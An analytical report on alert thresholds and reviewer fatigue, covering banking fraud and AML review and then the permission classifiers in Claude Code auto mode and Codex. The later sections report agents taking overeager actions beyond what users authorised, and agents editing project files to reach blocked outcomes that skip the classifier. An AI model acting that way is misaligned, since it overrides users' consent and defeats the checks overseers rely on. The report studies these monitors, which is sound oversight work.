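Under the higher limit, a firm can process a small suspicious payment without waiting for consent, but it must still file an ordinary SAR. The main danger is that criminals will split large payments. Someone could move £27,000 in ten payments of £2,700, and the bank might report the pattern without having to hold any of them. Ministers accepted this risk and promised to keep the limit under review. They will need to watch for splitting, because the 2024 figures reflect how people behaved when payments above £1,000 still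 needed consent.

### Payments started by AI agents

EU authentication rules suit an agent that finds a product and then asks its user to confirm the purchase. When a customer authenticates an online payment, the authentication applies to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. A user can't authenticate an instruction such as "buy these shoes from the first shop that sells them for under €120", because neither the shop nor the exact price is known yet.

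To let the agent pay while its user is asleep, the payment needs another route. The user may have authenticated an agreement that lets a particular shop charge the card later, as with a subscription, or may have added the shop to a list of trusted payees held by the bank. Both require the user to choose the shop in advance. Otherwise, the payment provider could use the low-risk exemption. For a €119 card payment, the provider would need a fraud rate of 0.06% or less and a risk check that found no warning signs.

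An agent may show several signs of fraud when it connects from unfamiliar software, shops at unusual hours or buys from places its user has never visited. A provider that treats all of this as suspicious will keep asking the user to confirm, which defeats the purpose of the agent, but a provider that learns to ignore these signs may also miss a thief's agent.

The fraud rate would also be a poor measure of how well agents shop. It counts unauthorised and fraudulent payments, so it would probably not change if an agent bought the wrong size or overpaid within its instructions.

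Payment companies have designed ways to record what a user allowed an agent to do. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In its original design, software creates digitally signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records the user's instructions and limits, such as a maximum price, for purchases the agent will make alone. A cart mandate records the exact items and price, which the user signs if present. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

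The card networks' schemes focus on identifying the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token linked to one registered agent, so the bank can recognise that agent's payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, has agents sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell the agents from malicious bots.

These records do not exempt a payment from authentication, but they can help settle disputes. If the intent mandate has a €120 limit and the agent spends €140, the user can show that the agent exceeded its instructions. The records help much less if a fake shop tricks the agent into spending €119, because every signature would be valid and the purchase would be within the limit.

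The UK's consent rules depend on whether a firm suspects that the money is criminal, so they should also apply when an agent starts the payment. The agent could wait seven working days without learning why. If it then tried to finish its task by splitting the payment or using another account, it would be doing what a money launderer does, and the bank would have more reason to be suspicious.

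## How reviewers perform when most alerts are false

In the cost formula for card fraud, reviewers catch a constant share of frauds (80% in the examples), however many alerts the bank raises. But a reviewer who has just closed 300 harmless alerts may read the next one less carefully than the first. People call this decline alert fatigue. The term covers at least four different effects, and a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

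### Four effects behind alert fatigue

Overload means that reviewers have too little time for their alerts. If the number of alerts doubles and the team stays the same size, reviewers have to spend half as long on each alert or leave some unread, as U.S. Bank did with nearly all of its wire-transfer alerts.

Reviewers lose trust in a particular source of alerts when they learn that it is often wrong. If a rule has been wrong 99 times out of 100, a reviewer expects its next alert to be false too and gives it less attention, even when there are few alerts to review. This is sensible up to a point, since an alert from a poor rule deserves less time. It does harm when reviewers discount the rule more than its record justifies, or keep ignoring it after the bank has improved it.

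People also miss rare targets when they have plenty of time and no reason to distrust the system. After many searches that find nothing, they stop looking sooner or want stronger evidence before they report a target.

Over-reliance means adopting the system's recommendation instead of checking the evidence. It can lead a reviewer to approve a fraudulent transaction with a low risk score or refuse a genuine customer with a high one.

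Any of the four causes can lower the catch rate, so a bank can't tell from a low rate alone which one is responsible. It could find out by adding known fraud cases to the queue and changing one condition at a time.

| Effect | What the bank changes | Result that points to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The length of the queue, with the same mix of alerts | Reviewers spend less time on each alert and miss more frauds when the queue is long |
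| Loss of trust | The rule named as the source of an alert | Reviewers miss more of the same frauds when the alert names a rule with a poor record |
| Missing rare targets | The share of alerts that are frauds, with the same rules and queue length | Reviewers miss more frauds when frauds are rare, whichever rule raised the alert |
| Over-reliance | The score, which the bank shows, hides or deliberately gets wrong | Decisions follow the score even when it is wrong |

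Loss of trust and missing rare targets are hard to separate in a bank's ordinary records, because a rule with low precision produces both.

### Experiments with rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Each person did 200 searches with a tool present half the time, 200 with one present 10% of the time, and 2,000 with one present 1% of the time. They earned points and learned after each answer whether they were right. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. No alarm system was involved, so distrust of alarms can't explain the difference.

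*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment with 20 people but let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of searches with a target | Targets missed, no corrections | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The researchers concluded that people often noticed the rare target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Each group had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect that remained after people corrected their answers.

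Hasty key presses do not explain all the misses in harder searches. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for either of two letters among 24 similar shapes. Each letter was present in 10% of the searches. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets. In more than half of these misses they had never looked at the target, so an undo button would not have helped. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people.

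Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If investigators respond the same way, they could miss a new kind of fraud even in a queue with plenty of familiar fraud.

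Other researchers have found the low prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the effect, since *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that new screeners also missed rare targets. The evidence on radiologists is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite a study that found the effect in trained radiologists, while Fleck and Mitroff cite a large one that found no significant effect.

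The share of targets an investigator sees is the precision of the alerts, not the base rate of fraud among all payments. At the merchant in the fraud-analyst experiments below, 15% of the payments sent for review were fraudulent. In the survey of large American banks, about 4% of money-laundering alerts led to a report. In the sanctions example, one alert in 25,000 was a true match. The experiments therefore raise the most concern about sanctions screening and the least about card fraud.

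Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per search, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fraud analysts compare a customer's records with a list at about the radiologists' pace, so habitual key presses probably explain fewer of their misses.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In some judgement tasks, people widen their idea of a target when clear examples become rare. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) examines whether feedback determines which effect appears. A money-laundering investigator gets little feedback, and might respond to a run of harmless alerts by reporting mildly odd behaviour.

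### Remedies that raised detection

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to a visual search task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It interrupted the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had found them. False alarms also rose, so people may have found more targets partly because they were more willing to say "yes".

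Becker and colleagues compared such bursts with known targets scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students did 250 searches, 10% of which contained a target. In one condition they added a burst of 50 searches, half with targets, and in the other they scattered 50 extra searches, all with targets. Both methods raised detection in the original 250 searches by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A further experiment suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

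When people had to look for two different letters and all the inserted targets were the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. A bank that planted only stolen-card frauds in its queue should therefore not expect its investigators to find more account takeovers.

Airports already use this method. Their software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, notifies the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real, and tracks who needs more training. But this is not always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

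Breaks appear to improve people's comfort more than their accuracy. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser et al., 2020), professional screeners examined simulated baggage images for an hour. Those who worked straight through detected as much as those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, but they reported slightly more distress, according to *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?* (Sterchi, 2023). Because the test lasted only an hour, it doesn't show whether the same holds over a full shift with a backlog.

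Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more of the rare targets when finding them earned a larger reward, but how often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than the reward.

### Why a high override rate does not prove inattention

Suppose 5 of 100 alerts are real. A perfect reviewer dismisses the other 95, for an override rate of 95%. A careless reviewer who dismisses 95 at random has the same override rate but catches, on average, only one of the 20 real cases in every 400 alerts. A reviewer who dismisses everything has a rate only five percentage points higher and catches nothing. The override rate has to be compared with the share of alerts that were false.

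Hospitals have studied reviewers' performance more directly than banks have, because a doctor can later judge whether a colleague was right to ignore a warning. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them and overrode the rest. The researchers then randomly sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68% of these 496 decisions appropriate.

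The other 32% put patients at greater risk of problems such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The 60% override rate therefore combined many sound decisions with a substantial number of dangerous ones. The sample covers only the most frequent overriders, so the share for all prescribers may differ. In their systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) also distinguish how often doctors override alerts from whether they are right to do so.

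Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's computers for attacks, are closer to fraud teams. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 members of one such centre classified 83% of real alarms correctly but seldom gave a correct reason. That score means little without knowing what share of the alarms were false, because if most were, a person who dismissed every alarm would also be right most of the time. Asking for a reason is a better test, although an experienced analyst may recognise a false alarm without being able to explain how.

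Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter in security operations centres. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied analysts' own views of the problem. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) also relied on interviews, but the 2026 study cites it as arguing that false positives do not significantly affect a centre's work. Both could be right if analysts can dismiss most false alarms in seconds. Interviews can't settle the disagreement because analysts don't know about the attacks they missed.

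Vendors supply many of the more alarming claims. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a survey by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software. Hundreds of security professionals told Vectra that false alarms were causing burnout and letting real threats through. Employees are a good source on burnout, which matters in its own right, but their opinions do not measure the share of real threats that reviewers catch.

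### Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts

Few studies have directly measured how financial reviewers perform. Two useful experiments come from a large online retailer whose model approves low-risk payments, declines high-risk ones and sends the rest to analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed past payments in three stages. They first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six factors that had most affected the score. The researchers chose the sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent.

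In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same analysts. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, showed 500 payments in each condition, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The ranges in the table cover three methods of generating explanations.

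| Information shown | Share of payments that were fraudulent | Frauds caught | Genuine payments refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: data only | 50% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 50% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 50% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 s |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data only | 15% | 49% | 19% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 15% | 49% | 12% | 51 s |
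| Data, score and explanation | 15% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 s |

The analysts always caught less than half of the frauds, far below the 80% in the earlier examples. These payments were the hardest for the model to classify, so analysts might do better on clearer cases. But in the second experiment, every payment sent to a senior colleague counted as correctly decided, so the analysts' own catch rate was probably a little below 49%.

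In the first experiment, showing the score reduced accuracy from 62% to 51%, about the same as chance. The three analysts also agreed with each other less often when they saw the score. This suggests that over-reliance didn't cause the drop, because analysts who all simply followed the score should have agreed more often. But the test of agreement used too few payments to settle whether over-reliance was the cause.

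In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, entirely because analysts refused fewer genuine customers. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since approving every payment would have been 85% accurate. Revenue lost through wrong decisions, the researchers' preferred measure, barely changed.

About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment came from analysts sending fewer payments to a senior colleague. The reported averages add ten minutes for each payment sent, and the score cut the share sent from 5.9% to 2.2%. Practice may account for some of the remaining saving, because the analysts always worked without the score first.

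Explanations slowed the analysts without improving their decisions. Lists of irrelevant factors, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp, slowed them about as much as real explanations did. Analysts appeared to catch fewer frauds with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, as each condition had only about 75 frauds. Yet they felt sure of more of their decisions: 12% with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27–36% with a real explanation. A bank that asked its staff whether explanations helped would therefore probably keep them.

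The analysts caught a smaller share of frauds when frauds were more common, the reverse of the rare-target effect. But the comparison doesn't isolate rarity, since the second experiment also counted referrals as correct. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts brought expectations from their usual work, where fraud is less common.

Results from three people at one retailer are weak evidence for a general catch rate, and neither experiment tested money-laundering investigators. Banks seldom learn for certain whether a money-laundering alert was correct, but a researcher could at least measure how often two investigators reach the same conclusion about the same case.

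### When more alerts catch less fraud

Suppose a fraud team has 1,600 minutes a day and divides them equally among its alerts. A lower cutoff sends the team more frauds but leaves it less time for each alert. The catch rates in the table are invented.

| Alerts a day | Minutes per alert | Frauds among the alerts | Precision | Catch rate | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 40 | 40% | 90% | 36 |
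| 200 | 8 | 60 | 30% | 80% | 48 |
| 400 | 4 | 75 | 19% | 60% | 45 |
| 800 | 2 | 85 | 11% | 40% | 34 |

The number of frauds caught is the number of frauds among the alerts multiplied by the catch rate. Lowering the cutoff to raise the number of alerts from 200 to 400 a day adds 15 frauds, of which the team catches 9. But the catch rate also falls from 80% to 60%, so the team misses 12 more of the 60 frauds that were among the original 200 alerts. Overall, it catches three fewer frauds a day. At 800 alerts, the team catches fewer frauds than it did at 100.

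The cost formula would not show this, because it is applied to each alert separately and leaves out the harm that each extra alert does to the review of all the others. In the earlier example, its cutoff for a $1,000 payment was about 0.6%. The last 400 alerts here contain 2.5% fraud, so on average they are well above the cutoff, even if using the 40% catch rate raises it to about 1.2%.

The right remedy depends on which effect lowers the catch rate. If the team is overloaded at 400 alerts, doubling its size would restore eight minutes per alert and an 80% catch rate, so it would catch 60 frauds. If reviewers miss frauds because frauds are rare, the larger team would still catch only 45, and the bank would do better to improve precision or plant known frauds among the alerts.

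The team could also keep spending eight minutes on each alert and work down a ranked list. It would then read the top 200 of the 800 alerts and catch 48 frauds, provided the unread alerts did not distract it. The 600 unread alerts would contain another 25 frauds.

The two experiments with the fraud analysts didn't vary the number of alerts, so they don't show where the peak is for a real team. One analyst found the test much less stressful than live work because there were fewer payments to review in the time available.

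A bank can estimate how its reviewers' catch rate changes with alert volume by planting known frauds at different volumes. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted frauds, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Planting also raises the share of alerts that are real. This matters little in a queue where 19% already are, but in sanctions screening, where real matches are rarer, the test would probably overstate how well reviewers perform once the planting stops.

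## Permission prompts and automatic review in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Its default settings used to require the user to approve every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to deleting a database. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team.

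### From user approval to automatic review

Many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For many users, the alternative to auto mode was therefore little or no review.

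At first, auto mode was optional for large companies and for customers who use Claude Code through cloud providers. From version 2.1.283 it is the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers.

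### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes the route that each action takes:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also allows specific actions that the user has approved in advance.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because users can inspect and reverse them with version control, which records every change.
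3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running where no user can answer, it stops.

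This gate is instructed to block when in doubt, which acts like a low cutoff even though there is no numerical score. The second check then removes most of the false alerts. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off security logs. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, but the agent requested a role with full control of the account, and the classifier blocked the request.

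When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside users' broadest approval rules, such as permission to run any Python program. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

By August Anthropic had added hard bans, mainly on sending code or passwords to outside parties. To do this anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can also add their own bans. A hard ban works only when the classifier recognises the banned action. In March, before the hard bans were added, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated attempts to send data out.

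The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, without the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile text. Without this information, the classifier often can't check a fact that its decision depends on. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier's input may not show whose job it is.

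### What the two checks caught in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent, while trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Result | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

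The 17% figure (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%) is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Card-fraud models have the same problem when they learn only from the payments that investigators saw.

Anthropic does not report what share of all actions is dangerous. If it were 1 in 10,000, then among 10,000 actions the full pipeline would block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones and have an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one. Precision, the share of blocked actions that are dangerous, would be about 2%. It would be about 17% if 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, and 0.2% if 1 in 100,000 were.

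When most blocks are false, the number of blocks is weak evidence that a classifier is stopping dangerous actions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer article on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto could have seen the same figure even if its agents had never attempted anything dangerous.

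### Why a cheap false block lowers the cutoff

If a person had to investigate every block, a precision of 2% would create a lot of unnecessary work. According to Anthropic, an agent in auto mode only has to retry once after a false block, and it then usually finds another way to do the task.

If correct decisions cost nothing, the cost formula from card fraud says to block an action when its probability of harm exceeds c / (c + L), where c is the cost of blocking a harmless action and L is the loss from allowing a harmful one. If a harmful action does $100 of damage and a false block costs $10 because it stops an overnight task until the user returns, the cutoff is about 9%. If a false block costs only 2 cents for one retry, the cutoff is 0.02%. In the retry case, if 2% of blocked actions are harmful, the average block prevents $2 of damage for 2 cents, but paying a person $4 to investigate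 it would lose money.

The same figures can show whether the second check is worth having. At the assumed base rate, using the fast filter alone would catch about 0.1 more dangerous actions in every 10,000 actions and add about 810 false blocks, or roughly 7,800 false blocks for each extra dangerous action caught. At 2 cents each, those false blocks would cost $156, which is too much to prevent $100 of damage but well worth paying to prevent $1,000.

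Besides costing 2 cents each, false blocks count toward the limit of 20, after which Claude Code goes back to asking the user. They would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both checks. A team that leaves an agent running overnight needs both checks. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m.

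*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found a similar dependence when it compared classifiers that decide which permissions a task needs. The model RoBERTa-large granted fewer risky permissions, but in 21% of tasks it withheld at least one that the agent needed, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In the study's assessment, RoBERTa-large is the better choice when the classifier only records its decisions, and Haiku is better when a wrong refusal would make the task fail and the user needs tasks to finish.

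### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

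The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of the table follows from Anthropic's figures for the disagreements.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup for it in this study.

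The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits alert fatigue, and people in the visual-search experiments also missed targets most often when targets were rare. But testers who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may reflect a change in which testers were still answering prompts by then.

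The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but it may not be as large in ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which probably suits a classifier with written rules about such commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and a strong incentive to finish. A developer who could damage their company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic planted only one command per session, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after catching one, as they did when researchers added known targets to visual searches.

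Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. The missing figure probably matters little for testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, but without it the study can't show how much work each side would have interrupted, only how much each caught.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the classifier does better than people who have to approve actions constantly. But he points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

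Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker because users choose the mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, even if manual approval makes that work safer. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

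### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to the August announcement. The March article gave 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, just as the rate at which doctors override warnings can't. Users refuse about 300 prompts in 10,000. If only 1 of those 10,000 is dangerous, users must have refused at least 299 for some other reason, such as a command that would work but isn't what they wanted. A user could refuse 3% of prompts for reasons like this and still approve every dangerous one.

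Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, 39% of which users reject. This suggests that users read plans and feel free to refuse them, so a 97% approval rate isn't simply a habit of agreeing with the software. But a plan contains many choices that a user may dislike, while a single command may contain none. Rejecting a plan because it uses the wrong database doesn't show any skill at spotting danger. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention, because the right answer is known.

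### How experienced users supervise the agent

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, a month before auto mode, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

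Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

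Interrupting an agent works well when the user can undo its mistakes. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It used Claude to classify the actions and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test. Requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce about 80 prompts per 10,000 actions, mostly for emails that somebody wanted to send.

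People were also less involved when the work was harder to follow. They took some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

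### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for the classifier than Anthropic did. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many are deliberately vague. In one, the user says "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", in a system where similarly named jobs belong to other people. A fixed rule determines which items each request covers, and the researchers counted a change to any other item as unsafe.

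They ran the requests in auto mode in isolated copies of a work environment and examined the 253 actions that changed something.

| Type of action | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% |
| All | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% |

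Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different work. Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never checked. In the test environment, files inside the project folder controlled jobs and stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited those files instead, which auto mode allows without a check. These edits resemble the payments that TD Bank never monitored. Even if the classifier had caught 83% of the unsafe actions it received, the overall miss rate would have been about 47%.

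The rest of the gap comes from harder decisions. The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones, so across the four tasks combined it did no better than chance. It did better on cancelling jobs, where auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 harmless ones. The correct decision depended on which items belonged to the user, but the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier searches. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own tests, where most of the misses it examined were mistakes about consent.

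The classifier was stricter when the stakes were higher, which is consistent with the cost formula. When a request concerned live or shared systems, auto mode missed 75% of unsafe actions, compared with 88% for other requests, but it blocked 35% of harmless actions instead of 9%.

The 81% miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Over half of the actions in the test were unsafe, the environments were artificial, and the rule counted small oversteps as unsafe as well as large ones. The researchers used another AI model to judge each action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. They tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes, so it may now do better. But vague requests are common in real work, and the 89% from the tester study applies only to commands that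 were clearly dangerous.

Auto mode also made little difference to how many whole tasks the agent completed safely. The rate was 32.8% in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, with one attempt at each, so it could easily be due to chance.

A later independent test found a modest benefit from auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared approval systems on 682 tasks in which an agent could do harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On a separate set of harmless tasks, auto mode blocked a command the agent needed in 3.9% of cases. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the results are better evidence about its design than about the product Anthropic's customers use.

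The researchers' own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approver the changes before they become permanent. When it replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers were testing their own design, and it can't undo effects outside the isolated copy. Still, the result supports the idea that approvers often lack information about an action's effects, which stricter instructions would not supply.

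### Approval data from OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits what it can reach on the computer, and most actions inside the sandbox need no approval. In a mode called Auto-review, a separate model checks requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this model can approve low-risk requests, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

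The website Claw Times, summarizing OpenAI's figures, reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests inside the company and that 99.93% of all actions ran, including those within the sandbox. These figures imply that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer. Auto-review approved a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do, which is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of carelessness.

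Claw Times also reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in simulated tests. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, and every dangerous action needs to leave the sandbox, Codex would reject about seven actions in 10,000. About 0.9 of those would be dangerous, a precision of about 13%. This estimate is probably too high, because an agent can also do damage inside the sandbox, for example by deleting the user's work. The 90.3% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because OpenAI used simulated actions and Anthropic used real ones.

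Codex data also show that a rejection sometimes costs more than a retry. In one sample of 720 requests, the reviewer rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of these and had to stop for the user after the other three. OpenAI reports more generally that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of rejections. If a question to the user costs $10 and a retry costs 2 cents, the average rejection in this sample costs about $4.30. For an action that would do $100 of damage, this raises the best cutoff for rejection from a 0.02% chance of harm to about 4%.

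After a rejection, Codex users can approve that exact action for one retry, according to OpenAI's documentation. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of rejection. Codex also notifies the agent when a review has timed out, so that the agent doesn't treat the delay as a judgement that the action is unsafe.

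### Results under deliberate attack

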